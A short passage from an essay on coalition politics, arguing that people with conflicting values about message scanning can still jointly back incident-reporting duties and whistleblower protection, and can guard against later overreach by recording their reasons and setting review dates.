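The critics are right that some of these conflicts are about values rather than facts. A joint workshop will not reconcile someone who thinks the state may never scan innocent people's messages with someone who would allow it to prevent a million deaths. But this is a poor reason to reject incident reports or whistleblower protection, which both can support without giving anything up. People who support such a law for different reasons can protect themselves by putting those reasons on the record, naming the provisions that each would refuse to drop, and setting a date for review. If a government later tries to extend a reporting duty into a search of private messages,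 those who supported the duty for other reasons can show that they never agreed to such searches.
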